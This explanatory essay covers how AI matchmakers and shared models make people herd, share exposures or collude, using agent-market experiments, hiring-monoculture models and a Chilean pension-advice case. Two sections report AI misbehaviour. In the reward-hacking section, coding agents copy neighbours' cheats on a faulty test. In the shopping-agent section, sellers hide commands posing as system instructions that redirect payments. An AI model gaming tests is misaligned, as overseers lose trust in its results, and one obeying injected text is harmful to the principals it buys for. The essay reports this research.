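# AI Matchmakers and Correlated Behaviour: Herding, Shared Exposures and Cartels

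## How one intermediary can make many people act alike

Suppose a company runs a program that advises five thousand wheat growers when to sell their crop. Each grower enters how much grain they have stored and when their next loan payment is due, and every morning the program recommends selling or waiting. No grower knows who else subscribes. Yet if the program advises most of them to sell on the same morning, thousands of truckloads reach the market together, and that alone may lower the price.

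The company is a matchmaker, meaning a system or firm that serves many principals at once by matching, advising or acting for them. Economists call this an intermediary, and cartel lawyers call such a firm the hub. A principal is a person or firm that an adviser, a program or an AI agent acts for. Here, the growers are the principals. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a principal, such as buying, bidding or negotiating. The wheat program would become an AI agent if it sold the grain itself. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "principal" and "agent" in much this way, and they acknowledge that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear.

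The morning rush to sell is a case of herding, in which many parties make the same choice because they follow the same signal or one another. The resulting drop in price is price pressure, a change caused by the volume of selling rather than by news about what wheat is worth. Common exposure means that many people hold or depend on the same thing, whatever they do on a given day. If the program had steered all 5,000 growers into one variety of wheat, a new strain of fungus could ruin them in the same season. Collusion means that rivals keep prices or other terms less competitive than they would be if each rival decided independently, and a cartel does this by agreement. The benchmarks are the competitive price, which each rival picks when it considers only its own profit, and the joint-profit price, which maximises the rivals' combined profit. If the program had advised every grower to hold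 grain back until the mills paid more, the price would have moved from the competitive one towards the joint-profit one.

Herding and common exposure mostly hurt the clients, so the clients have some reason to complain. Collusion benefits the clients at the expense of the mills and whoever buys the bread. Either kind of harm can grow into systemic risk, the risk that a whole market or system fails rather than just one member. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term to finance and extends it to power grids and welfare systems.

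Hammond and colleagues sort failures differently, by asking whether anyone wants the AI agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly differing goals where some could have done better without anyone doing worse. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as in a competitive market. Growers who flood the market against their own interest would probably count as conflict. Common exposure fits none of the three. Hammond and colleagues treat it separately, as "homogeneity and correlated failures", one instance of a risk factor they call network effects, meaning the consequences of how a network's members are connected.

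### Four routes

The simplest way for an intermediary to make many people act alike is to send them all the same signal. If it tells its clients to "sell today", those who trust it act within hours of each other. Even good advice can do damage if too many clients follow it too quickly for the market to absorb their trades.

Even when every client gets a different message, all the recommendations can come from a single model. Each grower asks a private question and gets a private answer, but the same training data and the same mistakes shape all the answers. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical paper on teams of AI agents, starts from the observation that agents with the same base model and prompt often share systematic errors. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to spread because few developers can afford to train the strongest models, so many AI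 agents will run on the same few. Researchers call this reliance of many decision-makers on one model algorithmic monoculture. It is harder to notice than a broadcast because each client gets advice that looks personal.

Clients may also give the program private figures that they would never show a rival. The program bases its recommendations on everyone's figures, so its advice to one grower depends on how much the neighbours have in storage. A seller who does not know its rivals' stocks has to guess, which makes it wary of asking too high a price, and advice based on the pooled data removes the need to guess. Competitors can therefore coordinate through a common intermediary without speaking to each other. Cartel lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the intermediary as the hub and the competitors as the spokes.

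Finally, a matchmaker can put its clients in contact, by introducing them or by letting their AI agents negotiate. Introductions may be the purpose of the service, as when a program pairs a grower with a mill. But once in contact, clients can copy each other, and rivals can make deals that don't appear in the matchmaker's recommendations.

Broadcasts lead most directly to herding, common models to shared exposures, and pooled data or contact to collusion. These links are loose, though, and a broadcast can also lead to collusion if it recommends that rivals "ask five per cent more".

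### Telling the adviser from the weather

Growers also act alike for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a drought that hits all of them or loans that fall due in the same month. Engineered correlation is the part of the similarity that comes from the shared matchmaker's design, its data or someone's steering of it, whether or not its maker intended the effect. In principle, one could measure it by comparing how alike the growers act with how alike they would act if each had a separate adviser.

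Nobody observes that counterfactual, and it can't be inferred just from how similarly people behave. The economist Manski (2006) gives two standard explanations for why group members behave alike. Under endogenous effects, a person becomes more likely to do something because others in the group do it. Under correlated effects, the members face similar environments and would have acted alike anyway. Manski compares the problem to watching people and their mirror images move together. However often they watched, an observer could not tell which moves which without already knowing something about optics. His paper on this "reflection problem", *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), found that inference is impossible unless the researcher already knows who belongs to which group.

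A matchmaker makes it harder to tell why people act alike, for two reasons. First, its advice is part of its clients' environment, so the correlation it creates is largely a "correlated effect", like the correlation caused by the drought. A researcher who ruled out copying among growers would still have to separate the program's effect from the weather's. Second, clients choose their adviser. Growers who sign up for a selling program may already be larger, more indebted or more nervous than their neighbours, and so more like one another. It helps to compare them with similar growers who never subscribed, or to study a change in the advice made for reasons unrelated to the market.

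Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves a related limit on what anyone can infer from matching reports alone. Suppose two reports agree and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If they come from independent sources, the agreement raises the chance that they are right to about 84.5 per cent. If one is a copy of the other, the chance stays at 70 per cent. The reports look identical in both cases, so any estimate based on them alone must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one case. Bara grants that similarity is some evidence of a common origin, but it was a poor guide in a test with AI-written reports. A program meant to group duplicate reports responded strongly to changes in how the reports presented their content, but barely to a fourfold change in the number of true sources.

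### What the crowd is worth

Likeness matters because independent mistakes cancel out and shared ones do not. Take N clients and let each client's decision be a number, say the tonnes sold today. Each number has variance s², the usual measure of spread, and any two have correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated decisions and 1 for ones that move in lockstep. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances, each s², and N(N − 1) covariances, each rs², one for every ordered pair of clients. The average is the total divided by N, so its variance is the total's variance divided by N²:

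variance of the average = s²/N + (N − 1)rs²/N = s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

As more clients join, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r stays the same, so the variance never falls below s²r. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the formula still holds with r as their average.

The effective number of independent decision-makers is the number of unrelated ones whose average would have the same spread. The average of M unrelated decision-makers has a variance of s²/M, and setting that equal to the expression above gives M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r). Bara traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where polling people from one village gives less information than polling the same number from all over the country. For 1,000 clients at r = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99.9 = 100.9, so they are equivalent to about 10 independent clients.

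| Clients | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

If a matchmaker raises the correlation between each pair of its 1,000 clients from 0.01 to 0.1, the effective number of independent clients falls from 91 to about 10, though a correlation of 0.1 would barely show in a scatter plot of two growers' sales. Copies of one AI model may be much more strongly correlated from the start. When Bara had a small language model read the same documents many times, its errors correlated at about 0.72. At that level, any number of copies is equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent readers.

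The same arithmetic applies to the risk of overload. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses it for yes-or-no decisions, where the variance of the number of people who say yes is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)r. Suppose 1,000 of the growers deliver to the same mills, each has an even chance of sending one truckload today, and the mills can unload 600. If the growers decide independently, an average of 500 trucks arrive, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the mills practically never overflow. At r = 0.1 the average is still 500, but the standard deviation rises to about 159.

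How often the mills overflow then depends on more than r. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* models correlation by assuming that all agents act identically with probability r and otherwise decide independently. Under that model, nine days in ten look normal, and all 1,000 trucks turn up on about one day in twenty. If instead the program shifts everyone's chance of selling a little up or down each day (a beta distribution with the same r), the mills overflow on more than one day in four, usually by much less. So r measures the overall size of the swings, but not whether they are frequent and small or rare and large.

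### When each client's best move depends on the others

So far the clients have simply followed advice, but often their best choice also depends on what other clients do. Strategic complementarity means that each party gains more from an action when others take it too. Cooper and John (1988) credit the idea to Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, they write a party's payoff as V(e, E), where e is that party's action and E is everyone else's. Under complementarity, a rise in E increases the gain from raising e slightly. Prices among rival sellers are a standard example, because when the others charge more, a seller can usually gain by charging more too.

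Complementarity magnifies the effect of whatever a matchmaker does. Let b be the amount by which one party raises its action when all the others raise theirs by one unit. In Cooper and John's model, a nudge that would move one party by one unit on its own moves the total by 1/(1 − b), which is 2 units if b is 0.5 and 10 if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, there may be several stable outcomes, and everyone can be stuck in a poor one because nobody gains by changing course alone. Cooper and John observe that a way to coordinate would let the parties reach the better outcome. A matchmaker could provide that coordination, but it could also set off a panic in which each grower sells today for fear that the rest will.

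With strategic substitutes, by contrast, an action becomes less rewarding when others take it. Queues at a mill are an example, and giving everyone the same advice about which mill to use is close to the worst advice. In experiments in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents that saw the same evidence crowded into one option and left capacity elsewhere unused. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that giving each agent a private random number made their choices nearly independent.

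A matchmaker can do better, though, by coordinating people's choices than by keeping them independent, as a traffic light does. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) gives the example of two drivers at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go each loses 100. Without a light, the only equilibrium that treats both drivers alike has each stopping at random 100 times in 101. Both then gain nothing on average, and they occasionally crash. A light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, half the time each way, gives each an average of one half with no crashes. The drivers have reason to obey it, because a driver who sees red can infer that the other has a green light, so going would mean losing 100. A driver who sees green can infer that the other will stop, so going gains 1.

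The light is a correlating device. Robert Aumann introduced the general concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. In the version given in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987), chance picks a combination of actions, and each player is told only their own part, as a suggestion. This is an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from their suggestion while the others follow theirs. The light makes the two drivers do opposite things, so their correlation is −1 and the variance formula gives zero, meaning that exactly one car goes every time. A matchmaker that sends different, well-chosen suggestions to different clients could likewise spread the growers' trucks over the week.

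Aumann also shows that such a device cannot make players cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In his version, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets nothing. Tossing a coin to choose the lone defector would give each player an average of 3. But this is not an equilibrium, because the player told to cooperate always does better by defecting. A price cartel has much the same structure, so in a single round firms would have reason to ignore a recommendation to keep prices high. Keeping prices high would require something more, such as repeated dealings or a way to detect and punish firms that undercut.

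### When acting alike is good

Acting alike is often harmless or useful. If frost is coming and the program warns all 5,000 growers, they should all harvest, and r will be high that week because the advice was right. Common standards are worth having even when the choice of standard is arbitrary. Hammond and colleagues ran a small simulation with two older language models, one trained to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, following Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, against 2 of 40 for models without that training. Either convention works well on its own, and the failures came only from mixing them. Better matches also help, since a grower with hard wheat and a mill that wants it both gain from finding each other.

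The same act can be both useful and harmful. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among AI agents, lists telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem, which other researchers call the boundary problem. For example, a program that spreads the growers' deliveries over the week shortens the queue at the mill. It also keeps grain off the market on Monday, so the mill may have to pay more for what arrives.

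## AI agents that find partners and close deals for people

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes "background networking", in which every subscriber has an AI helper that constantly looks for people they might want to trade, work or campaign with. Subscribers can type in their wishes, or hand over their emails, social media posts and chatbot history so that a language model can work out what they want. The model writes a private profile and can interview the subscriber if their wishes are unclear. The profiles go into a searchable registry that reveals just enough about each person to show whether a match is worth exploring. When two profiles fit, the helpers notify the subscribers or take the first steps for them.

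The same registry could introduce two cement makers who would each like to charge more. Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could serve price-setting, crime rings and even coup plots. Cement makers tend to know their rivals already, though, so a cartel's main difficulty is probably making sure that no member secretly undercuts the others. The same article sketches an AI auditor for legal audits and supply chains that would suit a cartel just as well. It would read one party's confidential records, tell the other party whether the first has kept its promise, and then delete the data.

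The article also leaves a privacy conflict unsolved. Companies and governments can use the profiles for surveillance if many people can read them, but criminals can collude through the registry unseen if nobody can. Forethought suggests a filter that controls who sees which data, but is "not sure how best to approach this problem". A filter would have to read the profiles to recognise a price-fixing match, so whoever ran it would know everyone's wishes. On balance, Forethought favours building some versions with care, because someone will probably build the technology anyway and the rest of society could use it to organise against the people who abuse it.

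### From a wish to a deal

An AI matchmaker that finds someone to repair a homeowner's historic staircase must first learn what she wants. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic survey of AI agents by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, describes two ways this can go wrong. She may be unable to say everything she wants, or the agent may misread what she says. House sellers can convey their wishes more easily than buyers, because a seller mostly trades price against speed while a buyer may care about dozens of things. The model guesses whatever a client leaves out, and it may well make much the same guess for a thousand clients.

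Next the agent searches, and it matters who supplied it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring themselves and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A lent agent has better access to the platform's data, but it may also steer visitors towards what the platform wants to sell, and it can steer all of them at once.

The agent then cuts its finds down to a shortlist. Most matching platforms, according to Shahidi and colleagues, show everyone the same "best" options, which leaves many people unmatched. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a better procedure in 1962, called deferred acceptance. Every homeowner applies to her favourite carpenter. Each carpenter provisionally keeps the applicants he likes best, up to the number he can serve, and turns away the others, who apply to their next choice. He may drop an earlier applicant when one he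 prefers applies. Once the applications stop, the matches become final. The procedure spreads homeowners across different carpenters, and no homeowner and carpenter would both prefer each other to their final matches. Everyone has to provide a long ranking, which people find exhausting to write, but an AI agent could work one out from a paragraph about someone's tastes.

The agents then negotiate. A person has limited time to haggle, but an agent is limited only by computing power, so it can bargain with fifty carpenters at once and start a year early. Forethought proposes adding a neutral mediator that receives both sides' private limits and suggests a deal without revealing them. If the homeowner would pay up to $5,000 and the carpenter would accept $4,000, the mediator can tell that a deal is possible. Each side still has some incentive to misstate its limit to get a better deal, and Forethought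 acknowledges, citing impossibility theorems, that no mediator can eliminate this incentive without giving up many good deals.

Finally the agent closes, by accepting an offer and paying, either with or without asking its principal.

### A market of Claude agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went through all these stages with real goods. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes how, in December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they liked to bargain. The answers became standing instructions for each person's agent. The agents posted listings and haggled in plain English on Slack, a workplace chat platform, with no fixed procedure, and no human could step in or approve a deal. In the market whose deals were carried out, more than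 500 items were on offer and the agents struck 186 deals, for a total of just over $4,000. The employees then met and swapped the goods, and one of them received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time with the same people and goods, and revealed only afterwards which one was real. In the real market and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The mean price was $20.05, so each gap was about an eighth of it. A broken folding bike sold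 for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same owner and the same buyer.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, even though the survey showed them the results of all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the bundle Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that would often occur by chance.

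Anthropic's experiment did not measure whether the agents acted alike. They all ran on one developer's models, and there was no comparison market in which the agents came from unrelated developers or people haggled for themselves. The participants also wanted different things, which by itself would make their decisions differ. Two results bear on correlation indirectly. Haiku bargained poorly, which cost its users money as a group, and they could not see this shared exposure. The model also mattered more than the instructions. People who asked for aggressive bargaining got no statistically significant advantage once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. If that holds up, clients who ask for different styles may still get similar results from a shared model. With only 69 volunteers, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the instructions.

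### When everyone sends an agent

Sixty-nine agents could keep up with one another's listings. Strange Loop Canon's essay *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* uses a simulated market of customers and contractors to examine what happens as the number of agents grows. Each customer has six weights, adding up to 1, for how much they care about six attributes of a contractor. The value of a match is the sum of each weight times the contractor's score on that attribute, minus the cost of searching, and a match forms only if it is good enough for both sides. The platform cannot see the weights, so it estimates them from either a standard form or free text that a language model reads. Then either the customers search by messaging contractors in turn or the platform assigns the matches centrally.

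Matches were better when customers wrote free text than when they filled in the form. Most of the gain came from the model extracting more from what customers had written, and its follow-up questions added little. Better estimates allowed central matching to outperform search, provided that each message took enough of people's attention.

Once every customer in the simulation had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, and net welfare dropped by 88 per cent. If those figures share a baseline, contractors sent about 10 replies for every 48 they had sent before, so the share fell because there were fewer replies as well as more requests.

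This can happen even when agents don't share a model or a favourite contractor. Each agent gains by sending one more message, but the recipient spends the time reading it. Messages are strategic substitutes, like places in the queue at the mill. When Strange Loop Canon added money and an exchange to the simulation, most of the lost welfare came back. Agents could show through prices how much they wanted a match, so they no longer all had to contact each other. Communication then grew in proportion to the number of participants rather than its square. For 1,000 customers and 1,000 contractors, that means roughly a few thousand contacts instead of a million.

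The 88 per cent depends on what the simulation assumes about how many messages agents send and how much contractors can read, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem outside simulations, where AI-written applications flood employers. They also report that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages, a remedy similar to the prices.

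### Shared habits among shoppers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulates a market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives order proposals and pays for one. When assistants were given the three best-matching businesses, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Customers did worse when assistants relied on ordinary keyword search, and worse still when the search returned longer lists. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' welfare by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

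Part of the reason may be that the assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the mildest case was well below that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

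One impatient shopper does little harm, but if every shopper's agent is impatient in the same way, a restaurant gains more from replying quickly than from improving its food. A matchmaker that controlled the order in which proposals arrived could largely decide which businesses won. Shared weaknesses also let a dishonest seller use the same trick on many agents. Some businesses in the experiment hid commands disguised as system instructions in their descriptions. These often redirected all the payments of weaker models such as GPT-4o to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick. The models all date from 2025 and the simulated sellers could not adapt over time, so results today may differ.

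A seller's sales can depend heavily on which AI model shoppers use. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop with eight products in each of eight categories and shuffled their positions on the page at random. They told each model only to choose something good for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25 per cent of the time. In some categories a few products took most of the sales, and two stapler brands, Amazon Basics and Arrow, sold nothing. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it, and an instruction to ignore position made little difference.

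While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. When the researchers ran the same shop again with the new version, the Fitbit Versa lost 25.1 percentage points of market share and a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6. The most-chosen office lamp was now a different brand, and a slight preference for the bottom row had become a clear preference for the top one. If a shop sold 10,000 watches a week through such agents, it would sell about 2,500 fewer Versas a week after the update, with no change in customers' tastes, prices or products.

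This is a very clean case of engineered correlation, because only the adviser changed. But the experiment probably overstates how concentrated real demand would be, because every simulated shopper was identical and had no tastes of their own. Telling the models to put price first did make them more sensitive to price, so real customers with their own preferences should spread out somewhat. Demand would also be less concentrated if customers used different models. If they divided evenly among three unrelated models, an update to one would directly affect only a third of demand. If they all used the same model and said nothing about what they liked, the effective number of independent shoppers might be close to one.

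### One score for many employers

When employers screen applicants with the same score, an applicant is more likely to be rejected by all of them. Suppose ten employers each reject 70 per cent of applicants. If they judge independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or about 3 per cent. If all ten use the same score and cut-off, the chance is 70 per cent. Even if they follow a common judgement only one time in ten and judge independently otherwise, the chance is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.028, or about 9.5 per cent.

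Real judgements of an applicant are never fully independent, since a weak applicant gets rejected for good reasons. Using different AI models would not make them independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models are highly correlated, even in their mistakes, and warns that hiring systems could repeatedly screen out the same applicants.

The comparison between 3 and 70 per cent also assumes that employers can approve as many people as they like. That is roughly true of first interviews or loan applications, but not of jobs. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a large market with a fixed number of openings, where the same number of people are left without a job whether or not employers share a score. If the ten employers have 30 jobs each, 300 in all, for 1,000 applicants, a shared score leads them all to make offers to the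 same 300 people, who each accept one. With independent judgements, employers who each made 300 offers would reach about 970 people, too many for 300 jobs, so they have to approve fewer. For 300 people to get at least one offer, each employer can approve only a share q of applicants, where 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.3, which makes q about 3.5 per cent. In both cases, 700 people go without a job.

Using one shared score for all employers changes who gets hired. In the model of Peng and Garg, each employer sees an applicant's true value plus some random error. When employers judge separately, an applicant gets a job if the highest of their scores clears the bar. With many employers, and errors that are rarely extreme, the highest score sorts people almost perfectly by true value, so the best applicants nearly always get hired. Under a shared score, one unlucky error shuts a good applicant out everywhere.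 But a shared score that clears one bar clears them all, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. Some applicants are therefore more likely to get their favourite job under the shared score and less likely to get any job. Separate judgements also favour people who can send many applications. Peng and Garg leave aside racial or social bias, which a shared score could spread to every employer at once.

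Employers can also lose by sharing a ranking of candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each firm can do better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, but both would do better if neither used it.

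The proof starts from the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking does equally well with the shared ranking or its own. A firm using its own ranking does better when its rival also uses its own, less accurate ranking, because that rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. So at this level, both firms would gain if they both went back to their own rankings. If the shared ranking is only slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used their own.

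*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms rely on the same advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. A limit on the total loss also does not rule out harm to individuals, such as a good applicant whom every firm rejects because of one bad score.

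### Cheating that passes between neighbours

The agents discussed so far resemble one another because they share a model or a score. Agents can also learn from each other, and a matchmaker decides which ones meet. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how bad habits spread among AI agents that see each other's work. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that returns the answer the test expects. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

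Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Cheating occurred among 44 per cent of agents with at least one cheating neighbour, compared with 2 per cent of agents with none. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later.

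The gap between 44 and 2 per cent does not by itself show that agents influence one another, because a task that tempts one agent may tempt its neighbours too (Manski's reflection problem). Other experiments in the series avoid this problem by changing only what an agent sees. When Vaid added one cheat that the system had accepted to the record of teammates' work, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9 to 86 per cent. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

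Cheating did not always spread, however. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the networks ran on a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with no buying or selling, so it is unclear whether sales agents would also copy a rival's trick for keeping prices high.

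How the matchmaker arranges its introductions may matter too. In half the designs, an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, and in the other half Vaid reshuffled the links at random. Cheating reached 26 per cent of agents in the first kind of network and 34 per cent in the second, though the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. Warnings had a clearer effect. When the honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent. In smaller teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the warning came before the system had accepted or rejected the cheat, and 82 per cent if it came after the system had accepted it.

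## A Chilean pension adviser whose emails moved share prices

A single adviser can get many people to act together without any AI. From 2011, a Chilean firm called Felices y Forrados ("happy and loaded") emailed its subscribers short instructions to move their pension savings from one fund to another, and tens of thousands of people did so within days of each other. Economists know the date of every instruction up to early 2020 and how much money moved afterwards, so this case of deliberately correlated behaviour is unusually well measured.

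Chile replaced its state pension with individual savings accounts in 1980. Workers pay in 10 per cent of their income, up to a cap, and choose a private company to manage the money. Da, Larrain and colleagues (2016) report in *Coordinated Noise Trading* that these companies managed about $150 billion between 2011 and 2014, roughly 60 per cent of Chile's GDP. They held close to 30 per cent of the shares available to trade on the Chilean stock market and a similar proportion of the government bond market. Since 2002 each company has had to offer the same five funds, from A, the riskiest, to E, the safest. Fund A had to keep between 40 and 80 per cent of its money in Chilean and foreign shares, while fund E was almost entirely in Chilean bonds and cash. Savers could switch funds on any day at no charge.

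The companies' funds were also very similar. Chilean law penalised a company whose returns fell too far below its rivals' average, so managers had a reason to copy each other's portfolios. If savers at all six companies left fund A together, all six managers had to sell much the same shares.

Felices y Forrados charged about $20 a year. It recommended a fund but never a company, and gave little explanation. In each of its first 15 recommendations, up to January 2014, it told subscribers to put everything in either A or E. Da and colleagues found that it tended to favour A after a good week for Chilean shares and E after a good week for government bonds, although market data explained little of its timing.

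The firm owed much of its fame to a lucky start. Its first email, in July 2011, told people to move to fund E just before share prices fell sharply. Cuevas, Bernhardt and Sanclemente (2020), who had access to the firm's payment records, report in *Following the Pied Piper of Pensioners* that it had only 54 paying followers for its first four recommendations. Someone who followed every email from the first until March 2014 would have earned 26.5 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent in fund E and 15.8 per cent in fund A, and the firm featured this comparison prominently in its marketing. But someone who started with the fifth email, in March 2012, when the public was beginning to notice the firm, would have done worse than either fund. Most early followers did not pay and got the advice from friends or social media, so the number of subscribers understates how many people followed it.

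### Racing for a place in the queue

A request to switch funds that arrived before midnight counted for that day. The saver got the fund prices of two trading days later, and the money moved two days after that. If requests to enter or leave a fund exceeded 5 per cent of its assets, the company processed the first 5 per cent in the order they arrived and delayed the rest until the next day. At that rate, requests to withdraw 20 per cent of a fund would take about four days to process.

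The regulator meant this rule to prevent large, abrupt changes, but it also gave savers a reason to hurry. *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (Da, Larrain and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the study, concludes that the trading restrictions created strategic complementarity, which made the flows larger. A saver who expects thousands of others to leave fund A wants to leave first. People at the back of the queue stay in the fund while its managers sell, and probably get prices that those sales have already pushed down. So someone might follow advice they think is worthless because they expect others to follow it. The firm later added a traffic light to its website, where yellow meant that the recommendation might soon change, so the quickest savers could move even before the email.

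Only people who intended to switch needed to act before others, though. The effects on share prices faded within about three weeks, so someone who ignored the emails and stayed in fund A would have seen a dip followed by a recovery. Switching early was better than switching late, but savers decades from retirement would usually have done better still by staying in fund A.

### What the emails did to share prices

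Each recommendation moved $1 billion to $5 billion, or 10 to 20 per cent of a fund's assets. Da and colleagues estimate that a $2.5 billion switch between funds A and E would require managers to trade about $395 million of Chilean shares if they traded all their holdings in proportion. The Chilean stock market traded about $205 million a day.

To measure the effect on prices, the researchers took the daily return of the main Chilean share index after each of the first 15 emails and subtracted the return of a world share index to remove the effect of global news. They reversed the sign when the advice was to sell shares, so that a positive number meant a move in the direction of the advice. On the first trading day after an email, Chilean shares moved 1.06 per cent in that direction on average. The gap stayed roughly stable for another eight days and closed completely within 15 trading days.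 If the emails had contained real news about Chilean companies, prices should have stayed at their new level, so the reversal points to price pressure from trading. Government bonds tended to move the opposite way, as expected, but the moves were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Fund E held about 16 per cent of its assets in cash, so it could absorb large flows without trading many bonds.

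Since the firm was partly following recent prices, whatever prompted an email might also have moved the market the next day. To test for this, Da and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the firm's recommendations and used it to pick 17 dates between 2003 and 2006 when the firm, had it existed, might have sent an email. They found no significant price pressure after those dates, and no effect on US shares or US government bonds after the real emails. Controlling for past returns, interest rates, inflation and other market conditions reduced the first-day effect from 1.05 to 0.77 per cent.

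The placebo dates only roughly imitate the firm's behaviour, because market data predicted its emails poorly. The growth of the effect with the firm's audience is probably better evidence. The price effect was significant only for the last eight of the 15 emails, when the firm was well known, and the first-day move was then more than twice as large as for the first seven. Followers' age gives a similar check. The firm advertised mainly on social media, so its followers were probably young. One pension company, Modelo, had won a government auction for new workers, and its savers were 24 years old on average, compared with 38 in the whole system. In months when the firm recommended fund A, the average company's fund A received an inflow of 4.0 per cent of its assets, and Modelo's inflow was 7.8 percentage points higher.

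The effect also appeared where pension funds owned the most. Shares in the ten largest companies, which made up about half of the funds' Chilean shares, traded more heavily than usual for 11 days after an email, while smaller companies' shares did not. For each share, Da and colleagues multiplied the flow into or out of fund A by the share's weight in the fund, then divided by the company's market value. Shares with higher scores rose or fell more in the days after an email, and their prices were more volatile over the month.

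Fifteen events is a small sample. Shares had already moved 0.64 per cent in the direction of the advice on the day before an email. Da and colleagues left this out of their estimate because it might have prompted the recommendation, but some of it could also have come from people who guessed what the email would advise.

### What an elasticity of −0.45 means

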